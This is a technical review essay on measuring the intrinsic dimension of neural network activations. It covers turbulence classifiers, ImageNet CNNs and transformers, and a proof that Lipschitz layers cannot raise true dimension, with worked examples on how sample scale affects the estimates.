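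where $\omega(x)$ is the vorticity at position $x$ and the brackets are an average over positions and images. If points a distance $r$ apart tend to rotate the same way, $C(r)$ is positive. If their rotations are unrelated, it is zero. The Fourier transform of $C$ is the vorticity spectrum, which gives the strength of the rotation at each wavenumber.

This feature is close to the criterion that defines the classes. An appendix to Whittaker, Janik and Oz (2023), in *Turbulence Scaling from Deep Learning Diffusion Generative Models*, gives the relation

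$$E(k) = \frac{|\omega(k)|^2}{2k^2}.$$

The vorticity spectrum $|\omega(k)|^2$ therefore determines the energy spectrum. Where the energy spectrum falls as $k^{-5/3}$, the vorticity spectrum rises as $k^{1/3}$, or by 26% for each doubling of $k$. Researchers recognise turbulence in these simulations by its energy spectrum, so the network had learned much the same rule that people used to sort the images.

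A convolutional network can measure a spectrum easily. Suppose one of its filters responds to eddies of a certain size, and its responses across the image follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. Setting the negative responses to zero and then averaging over the whole image gives about $0.4\sigma$, which measures how strong eddies of that size are. Two such filters, one for large eddies and one for small, would give the rough slope of the spectrum, which may be why one or two directions were enough.

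Levi and Oz reached a compatible result without training a classifier. For each kind of image, they computed the covariance matrix of the pixels over 2,000 images and looked at how fast its eigenvalues fall from largest to smallest. Among the middle eigenvalues, turbulence and photographs each had a single characteristic rate of decline, chaos had several, and uncorrelated noise showed no such decline.

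| Images | Eigenvalue at rank $i$ | Change when the rank rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | $i^{-1}$ to $i^{-1.5}$ | falls to between 10% and 3% |
| Turbulence | about $i^{-1/3}$ | falls to about 46% |
| Uncorrelated noise | constant | none |
| Chaos | several different slopes | depends on the rank |

Levi and Oz conclude that turbulence and chaos are "distinguishable at the second moment level", meaning that averages of products of two pixels are enough to tell them apart. The table suggests that the same holds for photographs and uncorrelated noise, so every kind of task in the study may have had this shortcut.

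However, when they treated each image as a matrix and computed its singular values, chaos and turbulence looked nearly the same, and the larger difference was between compressible and incompressible fluids. Shuffling the rows of an image breaks up every eddy but leaves the singular values unchanged, so singular values miss much of the information about eddy size that a convolutional filter picks up. The result therefore may not mean that a classifier, which also sees one image at a time, needs more than the spectrum.

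### What the spectrum leaves out

Random noise can have exactly the same spectrum as a turbulent flow and still lack the cascade. The difference appears in averages of three velocities. Valadão, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamical role of vortices in the two-dimensional inverse cascade of turbulence*, use the relation

$$\langle(\delta_\ell u)^3\rangle = \tfrac{3}{2}\,\varepsilon\,\ell,$$

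where $\delta_\ell u$ is the difference in velocity between two points a distance $\ell$ apart, measured along the line joining them, and $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which energy moves to larger scales. In Gaussian noise, positive and negative differences are equally likely, so the left side is zero and no energy flows. A network that looks only at the spectrum can't tell the two apart, although the flow of energy between scales is central to what physicists mean by turbulence.

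The spectrum also varies from one turbulent flow to another. Valadão and colleagues separated the compact vortices in their simulations from the background flow. The vortices held only about 4% of the energy but distorted the spectrum enough to hide the $k^{-5/3}$ law. The background alone followed that law closely over almost a tenfold range of wavenumbers. A classifier that has learned the spectrum of one set of simulations could therefore fail on turbulence from another, especially if the stirring scale also differs. Testing the classifier on flows from other simulations shows how well it generalizes, but it could succeed simply because the spectra are similar.

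*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) proposes two tests that could help show whether the networks used the spectrum. The first deletes everything except the simple statistics, for example by replacing real images with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and covariance, and checks whether the network still gives the right answers. This can show that the spectrum is enough for the network to reach its answer. The second grafts the simple statistics of one class onto images of another and checks whether the network's answer changes. If the network classified a real turbulent flow as chaos once the flow was given a chaotic spectrum, that would be stronger evidence that it ignores everything else. Adversarial examples also change the network's answer, but they may alter other statistics along with the spectrum.

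The speed of training makes it more plausible that the networks rely on the spectrum. Belrose and colleagues found that image classifiers respond mainly to means and covariances early in training and become sensitive to more complicated statistics later. When they gave images of one class the pixel values typical of another, networks tended to assign them to the second class between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, most often at around 512. An earlier paper, *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), derives the start of this sequence for a single artificial neuron, whose weights first line up with the difference between the average images of the two classes.

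That first step should be of little use for turbulence and chaos, because clockwise and anticlockwise rotation are equally common in both, which makes the average image nearly blank. The next simplest statistic is the covariance, which contains the same information as the spectrum when a flow is statistically the same everywhere. A network that classifies nearly every image correctly using the covariance has little error left from which to learn subtler statistics, so longer training might change its representation less than it would on a harder task.

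### Harder questions about turbulence

Generating turbulence demands much more of a network than classifying it, because the network must get many of the flow's properties right at once, while a classifier can succeed with any one property that the other class lacks. In their follow-up, Whittaker and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, to produce new vorticity maps. The model had about 282 million adjustable weights and trained for 50 epochs on 5,000 snapshots. Its images reproduced the energy spectrum and averages of products of three and four velocity differences. The other kinds of generative model they had tried did not produce sufficiently realistic flows.

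The choice of labels matters even when the network only has to classify. Buzzicotti and Bonaccorso (2022), in *Classifying Turbulent Environments via Machine Learning*, simulated three-dimensional turbulence at ten rotation rates and trained a network to infer the rate from a single flat slice of the fluid's speed. They remark that sorting the slices into weak and strong rotation is fairly easy, while telling apart the rates within either group looks much harder. Their network had 400,000 training slices and needed roughly 160 epochs before its error levelled off. It also did better than a statistical method based on averages of powers of velocity and vorticity. Whittaker and colleagues used different fluids and networks, so the epoch counts are only loosely comparable. But the same slices can be labelled for an easy task or a hard one, and a network trained on the easy task could have a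 low effective dimension however intricate the flow.

Cleary and Page (2025), in *Estimating the Reynolds number dependence of the chaotic attractor dimension*, came closer to measuring the complexity of turbulence itself. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it, on a two-dimensional flow driven by a regular wave-like force. They designed the networks to use as few independent numbers as possible, and they treat this count as an estimated upper bound on the dimension of the set of states the flow visits. Above a Reynolds number of 40, the estimate grew roughly as $Re^{1/3}$, so an eightfold increase in the Reynolds number roughly doubled it.

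Their totals include 17 dimensions added for symmetries, 1 for sliding the pattern sideways and 16 for its shifted, reflected and rotated copies. The 16 is debatable, because sixteen copies of a surface have the same dimension as one. Even so, rebuilding the flow takes more numbers as the Reynolds number rises, whereas a classifier that separates turbulence from chaos could keep using the same one or two.

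## ImageNet classifiers before and after training

Training lowered the effective dimension of the fluid classifiers. Ansuini and colleagues used TwoNN to make a similar comparison for photographs. Their trained network had a much higher dimension than the untrained one in the middle layers, and a lower dimension only near the end.

### A rise and fall in 14 networks

They used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested 14 pretrained classifiers: AlexNet, the oldest, eight versions of VGG with 11 to 19 layers, and five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. They drew 500 images from each of the seven largest categories (five breeds of dog, koalas and one type of butterfly). They estimated the dimension of each category separately at selected layers and averaged the seven results.

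In the VGG networks and the ResNets, the dimension rose to a peak of 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, then fell steadily to low values in the last hidden layer. The rising parts of the curves nearly coincided when plotted against relative depth, although the deepest network has 14 times as many layers as the shallowest. AlexNet's dimension also rose and fell, but its peak was lower. The individual categories gave similar curves, so the shape isn't a result of averaging across categories.

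The dimension at the output was often around ten. Ansuini and colleagues suggest this is expected because $d$ yes-or-no features can label at most $2^d$ categories, so 1,000 categories need about ten. But the match may well be a coincidence. The argument assumes that each coordinate takes only two values. Without that assumption, one dimension can be enough, since a thousand points spaced around a circle can each have a linear score that is highest at that point. The dimension was also estimated for one category at a time, so it needn't depend on the number of categories.

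### How high the peak is

Each of these estimates used 450 images at a time. For a true dimension of 100, the random error is only about $100/\sqrt{450} \approx 5$, but the downward bias of neighbour estimates is a bigger problem.

Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, studied the same image categories again with AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets. Their TwoNN estimates for AlexNet, from input to output, were 30, 69, 65, 39, 28, 22 and 17, very close to the original curve. The maximum likelihood estimates also rose and then fell.

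They then tried to correct the bias. They simulated random points in balls of known dimension, up to 400, and chose the dimension whose simulated points best matched those in the layer. Each simulated cloud has as many points as the real one, so its estimate should have much the same bias. To match the clouds, they compared the ratios of neighbour distances and the angles between the directions from a point to its neighbours. The spread of these angles narrows as the dimension grows. Their average is less reliable, and in the networks it fell outside the range of the simulations. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the match both with and without the average angle.

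| Network | Peak layer, with average angle | Peak layer, without | Output, with average angle | Output, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17 | 115 | 22 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 197 | 18 | 20 |
| ResNet-18 | 37 | 248 | 29 | 33 |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 245 | 24 | 31 |

The peak layer here is the one with the highest estimate when the match ignores the average angle. When the match includes the average angle, AlexNet's peak layer has a lower estimate than its output, and in VGG-16 the two estimates are equal.

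The version without the average angle seems preferable because it was more accurate when Huang and colleagues tested both on a simulated 70-dimensional cloud whose points varied in overall size, as the activations for different images do. It gave 61, while the version with the average angle gave 17. So the hump is probably a real feature of the activations' geometry, but its height is very uncertain. A peak of 110 from TwoNN and one of 197 from the calibrated method can come from the same layer.

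### Lower dimension, fewer errors

Ansuini and colleagues measured the dimension of the last hidden layer on a larger sample of about 2,000 training images from all the categories. It ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. They compared it with top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right category isn't among the network's five highest-scoring ones. The correlation between dimension and error was 0.94 across the 14 networks and 0.99 across the five ResNets. They suggest that the dimension could serve as a proxy for accuracy on new images, since measuring it requires no test set.

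Fourteen networks from three families are less evidence than these figures suggest. Some of the spread in dimension could come from how the families build the last hidden layer. The ResNets average each filter's responses over the whole image, while AlexNet and VGG use layers of 4,096 units that combine responses from all positions. Among the five ResNets, the deeper networks have both lower error and lower dimension, but any two quantities that fall steadily with depth will correlate strongly in a sample of five, even if neither affects the other. Layer width does not explain the deeper ResNets' lower dimension, because the three deepest have 2,048 units in this layer and the other two have 512.

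One of the paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers asked whether the correlation would also appear among copies of one architecture trained from different random weights. Ansuini and colleagues trained 50 copies of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of −0.003. They point out that the copies' accuracies barely differed, which leaves little to correlate. That is fair, but it also means that the dimension doesn't help in choosing among the copies.

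Doimo looked for the same relationship between dimension and accuracy among the classes within a single ResNet-152. He estimated the dimension at the output for each of 895 ImageNet classes, using 1,300 training images per class. The estimates ranged from 13 to 29, with half between 18 and 21. With 1,300 images the random error is only about half a unit, so most of this spread is real. Accuracy hardly varied with dimension. He measured accuracy on the training images because the validation set has only 50 per class, and doing so may have hidden some of the relationship.

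The correlation therefore describes differences between architectures and doesn't show that classes with a low dimension are easier to recognise. Even across architectures it doesn't always hold, since other studies find that higher dimension is associated with better performance.

### VGG-16 with random and trained weights

Ansuini and colleagues measured the dimension of the same object categories in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. With random weights, the TwoNN estimate barely changed across layers, staying near its value for the images themselves, which is about 30 by Huang and colleagues' figure for the same categories. With trained weights, the estimate climbed to over 100 and then dropped to about 18 in the last hidden layer. Training more than tripled the dimension in the middle of the network and cut it by perhaps 40% at the end. The two curves cross on the way down,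 so someone who measured only at that depth would conclude that training had no effect.

Layer size alone doesn't explain the hump. VGG-16 turns 150,528 input values into 802,816 activations at its first pooling layer, which shrinks the grid of positions by keeping the largest value in each small block. The layers get smaller from there, with 401,408 activations at the second pooling layer, but the dimension kept growing after the number of activations began to fall. The untrained network has no hump, even though its layers are the same sizes.

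By contrast, the number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance had profiles of qualitatively the same shape in the trained and untrained networks. Ansuini and colleagues take this as a failure of the linear approach, but the sample size may have contributed. With 500 images of a category, the count can't exceed 450 even if the layer has hundreds of thousands of units, and this limit could hide differences in the wide middle layers. The result is also weak evidence about other linear measures. The participation ratio is far more sensitive than the 90% count to a few strengthened directions, so it might well have distinguished the two networks.

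Curvature does distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) estimates how strongly the surface containing the activations bends, and reports that this surface is completely flat towards the later layers of untrained networks, but not of trained ones.

Ansuini and colleagues explain the flat TwoNN profile in two steps. First, the images already have a low dimension, because large differences in brightness and contrast stretch the data along a few directions. Second, a layer with random weights acts roughly like an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection), which preserves the distances between points. TwoNN uses only those distances, so the low estimate at the input stays the same through the whole network.

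The second step is only an approximation, because setting negative values to zero and keeping the largest value in each block are not rotations, and both alter distances. Whether these changes have a significant combined effect over many layers depends on the architecture.

Ansuini and colleagues saw the same contrast between layers when they followed a VGG-16 through training on CIFAR-10. The dimension was initially similar across layers, then rose substantially in the early and middle layers and fell in the last ones. In the last hidden layer, it fell for about half an epoch, then rose slowly and settled at a higher value, without substantial overfitting. Half an epoch is very little training, so the network presumably made much of its progress while this layer's dimension was rising, which is the opposite of what the comparison between architectures would suggest.

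### Adding brightness and shuffling labels

If brightness is what keeps the input dimension low, removing it could produce the rise in the early layers. Ansuini and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where a small network with two convolutional layers showed no initial rise. To every pixel of image $x_i$ they added the same random amount:

$$x_i^{\star} = x_i + \lambda\,\xi_i,$$

with $\xi_i$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1 for each image and $\lambda = 100$. The shift is useless for recognising digits, but it stretches the cloud enormously in one direction. The TwoNN estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still got about 98% right on new ones, and its profile now had a hump.

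The perturbation makes the data more complicated, since locating an image now takes one more coordinate, its added brightness. TwoNN still gives a lower dimension because which images are neighbours now depends mostly on brightness. Two different digits with almost the same shift end up closer together than two similar digits with different shifts. With many more images, the neighbours would again be similar digits and the estimate should rise. The low input dimension is therefore partly an effect of scale, as it was for the noisy spiral, though here the irrelevant variation lowers the estimate.

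A convolutional filter can remove the shift in one step. If its weights $w_j$ cover the pixels $x_j$, its response to the shifted patch is

$$\sum_j w_j(x_j+\lambda\xi) = \sum_j w_jx_j + \lambda\xi\sum_j w_j,$$

and the last term vanishes when the weights add up to zero. Similar digits then become neighbours again and the estimate goes up, even though the layer has created no new coordinates. This fits with the proof by Schulte and Rügamer that the rising part of the hump can't be a rise in true dimension.

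The MNIST experiment shows that irrelevant variation can cause a hump, but not that it does so in ImageNet classifiers. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) looked for the mechanism in VGG-16. They showed 1,500 ImageNet photographs to a trained and a random network and measured how much a single unit's activation revealed about the brightness of the image patch it covers. Training greatly reduced the brightness information in the first layer. The trained filters had weights averaging close to zero, as the formula requires, while a small random filter often has weights that mostly share a sign, so it responds to overall brightness.

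Contrast fits this explanation less well. In the trained network, information about contrast increased up to the third convolutional layer, where it was higher than in the untrained network, and then dropped below the untrained level. The TwoNN dimension also rises over those first layers, so its early rise can't come from discarding every low-level feature. Removing brightness accounts for part of the rise, and filters that pick out edges and their orientations may account for more. Muratore and colleagues also found a rise and fall in dimension in recordings from rats looking at objects. TwoNN gave the lowest value in the first visual area, the highest in the third and a lower one in the fourth, although these estimates rest on only 131 to 260 neurons per area.

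In the other control, Ansuini and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and trained the same small network until it had memorised all of them. The dimension, which had fallen towards the output with the true labels, now grew considerably in the second half of the network. In the output layer it nearly reached ten, the maximum possible with ten output units. The images and the architecture were the same, so the images alone don't determine the dimension of the last layers. The learning rate and the number of epochs differed between the two runs, but these differences are unlikely to explain opposite trends.

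The result agrees with Janik and Witaszczyk's finding that networks that memorised random labels had the highest channel effective rank. Ansuini and colleagues propose using a rise in dimension in the final layers as a warning that a network has learned from inconsistent labels. But Janik and Witaszczyk's failed runs had low effective rank, so this warning might miss a network that never fit its labels.

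### ResNet-152 from the first epoch to the last

Doimo ran a larger before-and-after comparison on ResNet-152. He used 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes, and estimated the dimension with Gride, comparing the distances to the fourth and second neighbours. Unlike Ansuini and colleagues, he put all the classes in one sample. He measured the network with random weights, at several points during its 90 epochs of training, and at the end, when it classified 78.2% of the test images correctly.

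Even before training, ResNet-152 reduced the estimated dimension of its inputs. The profile sloped downwards, falling from 45 to 18 after the first convolution. Random layers in this network evidently don't behave like rotations, so the explanation for VGG-16 doesn't carry over.

The dimension rose quickly early in training, and the hump had formed by epochs 8 to 13. For the rest of training, the dimension stayed the same in roughly the first 10 to 30 layers and gradually fell in the layers towards the output. In the last hidden layer of the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the dimension instead dropped quickly and then rose slowly, so the order of expansion and compression differs between networks.

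In the fully trained ResNet-152, the dimension at the output was about 20, no lower than the 18 found in the untrained network, so the late compression mainly undid the early expansion. Ansuini and colleagues had found about 12 for the last hidden layer, one step before the output. Doimo's larger sample may explain part of the difference. It was about 50 times as large, which brings neighbours closer together, and his estimates increased as the neighbourhoods shrank.

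The claim that a trained network is simpler than an untrained one thus holds for the last hidden layer of VGG-16. It is false for the middle layers of both networks, and Doimo's figures don't support it at the output of ResNet-152. We can't attribute the difference between the two networks to architecture alone, because the studies also used different estimators, sample sizes and mixtures of classes. Still, saying that training "reduces dimension" means little without naming the layer and the network.

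### Easier images and networks without labels

The hump also depends on the dataset. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) compares ResNet-152 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a modified MNIST, in which the digits are shrunk to 20–40% of their size and moved to random places. More complex datasets had higher dimensions. The ImageNet network had the hump, while both versions of MNIST gave low, almost constant profiles.

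In the original MNIST, about 78% of an image's nearest neighbours in pixel space show the same digit, so a classifier could do well just by comparing pixels. Moving the digits around, as in the modified version, spoils this shortcut, and the network has to learn to ignore position and size. Yet the dimension profile stayed low and nearly flat, whereas the useless brightness shift, which left the task easy, produced a hump. A task can therefore become harder for a method that compares pixels without raising the dimension of a trained network.

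A hump doesn't require ready-made labels either. Image-GPT is a transformer, a type of network best known from language models, that learns to predict an image one pixel at a time without category labels. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) ran 90,000 ImageNet photographs through three sizes of it, averaging the activations over all positions in each image. The TwoNN dimension peaked at about 25, 28 and 32 in the small, medium and large models, then fell to about 22 in all three, around 40% of the way through the network. These peaks are much lower than the 100 to 120 in convolutional classifiers. Valeriani and colleagues suggest that this is partly because each layer of the small model represents an image with only 512 numbers.

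The two larger models had a second, shallower peak near the last layers. In the large model, the first peak appeared early in training, and the second grew mostly after the first was complete. Doimo's Gride estimates for a layer in the second peak rose from 24.3 to 28 during the last three quarters of training, while those for the minimum between the peaks fell slightly, from 25 to 24.2. With random weights, the large model's profile was flat, like VGG-16's but unlike ResNet-152's.

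In other transformers, the dimension rises and falls only once across the layers. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) reports this pattern in the attention heads, which combine information from different positions, of several vision transformers, whether or not they were trained with labels. In *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026), the TwoNN dimension of nearly every layer increases quickly early in training, and by the end it is highest at layer 8 of 12. *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024) applies the layer-by-layer measurement to medical images.

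Doimo reports that the middle layers of image-GPT with the lowest dimension, which lie between the two peaks, gave the highest classification accuracy, and that they match the layers where the model's developers had the most success with a simple linear classifier. Low dimension alone is not enough to find such layers, because the input and output of image-GPT also have low dimensions, and the categories are much harder to identify from the activations there.

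## The proof that true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer

In VGG-16, the TwoNN estimate rises from about 30 for the images to over 100 in the middle layers. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension, which TwoNN is meant to estimate, cannot rise from layer to layer, whether or not the network is trained. Their proof concerns the limit of vanishingly small distances, but every measurement relies on the gaps between a few hundred or a few thousand points. Most of the disagreement over what the measurements mean comes from this difference.

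### Dimension at a point

Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution of the inputs and $B(x,r)$ a ball of radius $r$ around the point $x$. The pointwise dimension measures how fast the probability inside the ball falls as the ball shrinks:

$$d_\mu(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

If points are spread evenly along a line of length 1, the ball contains a probability of $2r$ and the limit is 1. If they are spread evenly over a square of side 1, it contains $\pi r^2$ and the limit is 2. If a single point has positive probability $c$, a ball centered there always contains probability at least $c$, so the limit is 0. The ratio can converge slowly. For the line, it is 0.85 at $r=0.01$ and only 0.95 at $r=10^{-6}$. TwoNN, MLE and Gride all estimate this limit.

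A map $f$ is Lipschitz if some constant $L$ satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|$$

for every pair of points, so that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of $L$. Tripling every number has $L=3$, and ReLU has $L=1$. The square root is not Lipschitz near zero. It moves 0 and 0.0001 to 0 and 0.01, which are a hundred times as far apart, and the factor grows without limit for points closer to zero.

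Linear and convolutional layers, ReLU, pooling, residual additions and the usual normalisation steps are all Lipschitz. A chain of Lipschitz layers is also Lipschitz, with a constant no larger than the product of the layers' constants. Schulte and Rügamer list some layers that are not Lipschitz, such as those that round activations to a few allowed values or keep only the $k$ largest. Standard self-attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded, so the theorem holds for it on bounded sets of inputs.

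### The lemma and its proof

By the lemma, a Lipschitz map $f$ cannot raise the pointwise dimension. If $\nu$ is the distribution of the outputs and $y=f(x)$, then $d_\nu(y)\le d_\mu(x)$.

Every point within a distance $\rho$ of $x$ lands within $L\rho$ of $y$. The ball around $y$ therefore contains at least as much probability as the ball around $x$:

$$\nu(B(y,L\rho))\ \ge\ \mu(B(x,\rho)).$$

Take logarithms and divide by $\log(L\rho)$. This is negative once $\rho$ is small enough, so the inequality reverses:

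$$\frac{\log\nu(B(y,L\rho))}{\log(L\rho)}\ \le\ \frac{\log\mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log\rho+\log L}.$$

As $\rho$ goes to zero, $\log\rho$ goes to minus infinity while $\log L$ stays fixed, so $\log L$ becomes negligible. The left side becomes the dimension at $y$ and the right side the dimension at $x$. Applying the lemma to each layer in turn gives the theorem.

The dimension can still fall, as when a layer projects a square onto one of its sides and lowers the dimension from 2 to 1. The dimension stays the same if the map also has a Lipschitz inverse. Continuity alone would not be enough for the theorem. The Hilbert curve maps a line segment continuously onto a full square, raising the dimension from 1 to 2 by stretching ever smaller gaps by ever larger factors.

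The data may lie on several separate surfaces of different dimensions, perhaps one for koalas and another for butterflies. The lemma still applies, because a small enough ball around a point touches only one surface. Schulte and Rügamer also prove the result for the Hausdorff dimension, which gives a whole set one number. For a finite collection of surfaces, that number is the largest of their dimensions, so this maximum cannot rise either.

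Mixing categories therefore doesn't explain the rise in the measured profiles, which Schulte and Rügamer also found within single ImageNet categories.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) had already called such a rise impossible for smooth manifolds. It suggested that the early layers remove a stretched coordinate similar to the brightness shift that Ansuini and colleagues added to MNIST.

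### Bias against known dimension

To measure the estimators' error, Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 random points from balls of known dimension, 20 times for each dimension. Both TwoNN and MLE underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours in MLE did not remove the error. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in increasingly large surrounding spaces hardly changed the estimates, so layer width doesn't seem to cause the underestimation.

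The error is modest at low dimensions. For a 10-dimensional sphere, *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* gives TwoNN estimates of 9.2 from 625 points and 9.5 from 5,000.

The theorem shows that the estimates don't preserve the true order of the layers, at least in the early layers, where the estimates rise and the true dimension cannot. The ball tests don't rule out a correct order, because an estimator that is always too low could still rank layers correctly. Researchers who treat high estimates as lower bounds often rely on this when they compare layers. Correcting for the bias doesn't remove the rise, which is still there in the calibrated estimates of Huang and colleagues.

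### Why text has dimension zero

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so the possible finite prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The activations they produce in any layer can be numbered the same way. Each activation that occurs has some positive probability, so its pointwise dimension is 0, as for the single point above. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the true dimension is 0 in every layer of every language model.

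The calculation is correct, but the ratio in the definition approaches its limit only at extremely small $r$. For a prompt with probability $10^{-30}$ whose activations have no others nearby, the ratio is 10 at $r=10^{-3}$, 1 at $r=10^{-30}$, and 0.1 only at $r=10^{-300}$, which is far below the rounding error in the activations.

Schulte and Rügamer don't extend the argument to images, because light varies continuously and the discreteness comes only from recording it digitally. But there are only finitely many possible stored images, so by the strict definition their dimension is zero too. Treating images as continuous means choosing to ignore the smallest scales. Estimating dimension at the typical distance between photographs involves a similar choice, but it ignores everything below a much larger scale.

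### What moves the estimates

If the true dimension can't rise, something else must push the estimates up. Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through each model, recorded the last token's activations in every layer, and estimated their dimension with Gride at six neighbourhood sizes. The estimates rose in the early layers, as they had in the image classifiers.

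In those layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratios closer to 1. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 12. The ratio is 1.2, the average for six-dimensional data. If both distances grow by 10, the ratio falls to $22/20=1.1$, the average for eleven-dimensional data. Doubling both distances would leave the ratio unchanged.

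Layer width can't explain the rising estimates, because it is 4,096 throughout. Neither can the average cosine similarity between activations (a measure of how closely their directions agree), which stays near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia. The average length of the activation vectors grows along with the neighbour distances, but this could explain the rise only if the growth were uneven, because doubling every vector doubles every distance and leaves the ratios unchanged. In the convolutional networks, the estimates rise even though the vectors tend to get shorter with depth.

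The Gride estimates most closely matched the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, whose exponential is the effective rank. Like the estimates, this entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell again later. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar match in four convolutional networks and three vision transformers. They propose interpreting the profiles as showing how widely the variance spreads over linear directions.

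That can't be the whole explanation, because Ansuini and colleagues built a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the last hidden layer of VGG-16, and therefore the same entropy, but its TwoNN estimate was about a hundred times higher. Entropy and neighbour estimates may rise and fall together within a network without one determining the other. Schulte and Rügamer tested only trained models, so we don't know whether the match holds for random weights.

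### A circle that stays one-dimensional

A worked example shows how the theorem and a rising profile can both be right. Start with points $(\cos t,\sin t)$ spread evenly around a circle, and let a layer map each one to

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \ldots,\ \cos 50t,\ \sin 50t).$$

All 100 output coordinates have variance 1/2 and are uncorrelated with each other, so the participation ratio rises from 2 to 100 and the entropy from $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to $\ln 100\approx4.61$. The map is Lipschitz, with $L=\sqrt{1^2+2^2+\cdots+50^2}\approx207$. Its first two coordinates are the original circle, so the inverse is also Lipschitz and the true dimension remains 1.

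What TwoNN gives depends on how far apart the sampled points are.

| Angle between two points (radians) | Distance on the circle | Distance after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 9.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 10.20 |

Doubling a small angle nearly doubles the distance after the layer, while doubling a large one increases it by only 3%. With thousands of points, nearly all neighbours are separated by small angles, so TwoNN gives about 1 both before and after the layer. With 20 random points, most neighbours are so far apart that their distances after the layer are almost equal, so the estimate rises from about 1 to about 4.

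The proof does not rule out this rise because it discards $\log L$, which is negligible here only at distances far below $1/207$. The bound can be much weaker in a deep network. If each of 16 layers can double distances, the product of their constants is 65,536.

### The reply from scale

The best reply to Schulte and Rügamer is that the people who developed these methods never claimed to measure the limit. Facco and colleagues gave the example of a simulated molecule of $N$ atoms, whose dimension would be $3N$ with infinitely many snapshots. They called this figure "clearly irrelevant for practical purposes", because neighbouring atoms block most of the movements. They wanted to count the "soft" directions, in which the molecule can move appreciably. From 9,512 snapshots of a short piece of RNA, they estimated a dimension of about 8.5 or 9.5, depending on how they defined distance. Ansuini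 and colleagues likewise wrote that the dimension of real data "always depends on the scale of distances".

*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 points from a circle in 32-dimensional space, with a little noise in every direction, and got an estimate of 18.7. The paper counts this as a gross overestimate because a circle has dimension 1. But by the definition of pointwise dimension, the noise makes the true value 32, so 18.7 is too low. In the noisy tests of *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), TwoNN's bias went from negative to positive as the sample grew, as we'd expect if closer neighbours reveal more of the noise.

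The reply works only if the estimate is stable over a reasonable range of scales. The usual check is to thin the sample, but this is a weak test at the peak of the hump because thinning barely changes the scale in high dimensions. Keeping one point in ten multiplies the distances between neighbours by about $10^{1/d}$, which is 3.16 in two dimensions and only 1.02 in a hundred.

Two later research groups accept the theorem and study the estimates as descriptions of geometry. Huang and colleagues suggest that distance ratios close to 1 may inflate the early peak in image classifiers, and they study the shape of the profiles and how much it depends on calibration. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, tested the effect of scale directly. They took 10,000 passages, each ending in a noun, varied the number of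 different nouns from 1 to 10,000, and computed Gride from neighbours $k/2$ and $k$, with $k$ between 16 and 512.

Passages ending in the same noun tend to cluster. If each noun has $m$ passages and $k$ is smaller than $m$, all the neighbours can end in the same noun, and the estimate describes how one word varies with context. Once $k/2$ reaches $m$, both neighbours in the ratio must end in other nouns, and the estimate describes how the vocabulary is arranged. The change began at $k=m$, as predicted, in all eight models tested. A peak in the middle layers appeared at values of $k$ both below and above the transition, so it doesn't depend on one choice of scale. A second, sharper peak appeared only at the transition, and they consider it an artefact.

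### What remains of the comparison with untrained networks

A trained network and its untrained counterpart receive the same images, and neither can have more true degrees of freedom in any layer than the images have. Training therefore can't have created new degrees of freedom, even though the estimates for the middle of VGG-16 are about 30 with random weights and over 100 after training. The estimates reflect how the points are spaced. In an ideal cloud, an estimate of 30 means that a point's second-nearest neighbour is on average about 3% farther away than its nearest, and an estimate of 100 means that it is about 1% farther away.

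A lower estimate after training is harder to interpret, because the theorem allows a real drop. A layer can erase a coordinate, for instance by setting a unit to zero for every image. But shrinking a coordinate to a thousandth of its size can also lower the estimate, even though the true dimension stays the same. TwoNN can't distinguish the two cases unless the sample is dense enough to resolve the shrunken coordinate.

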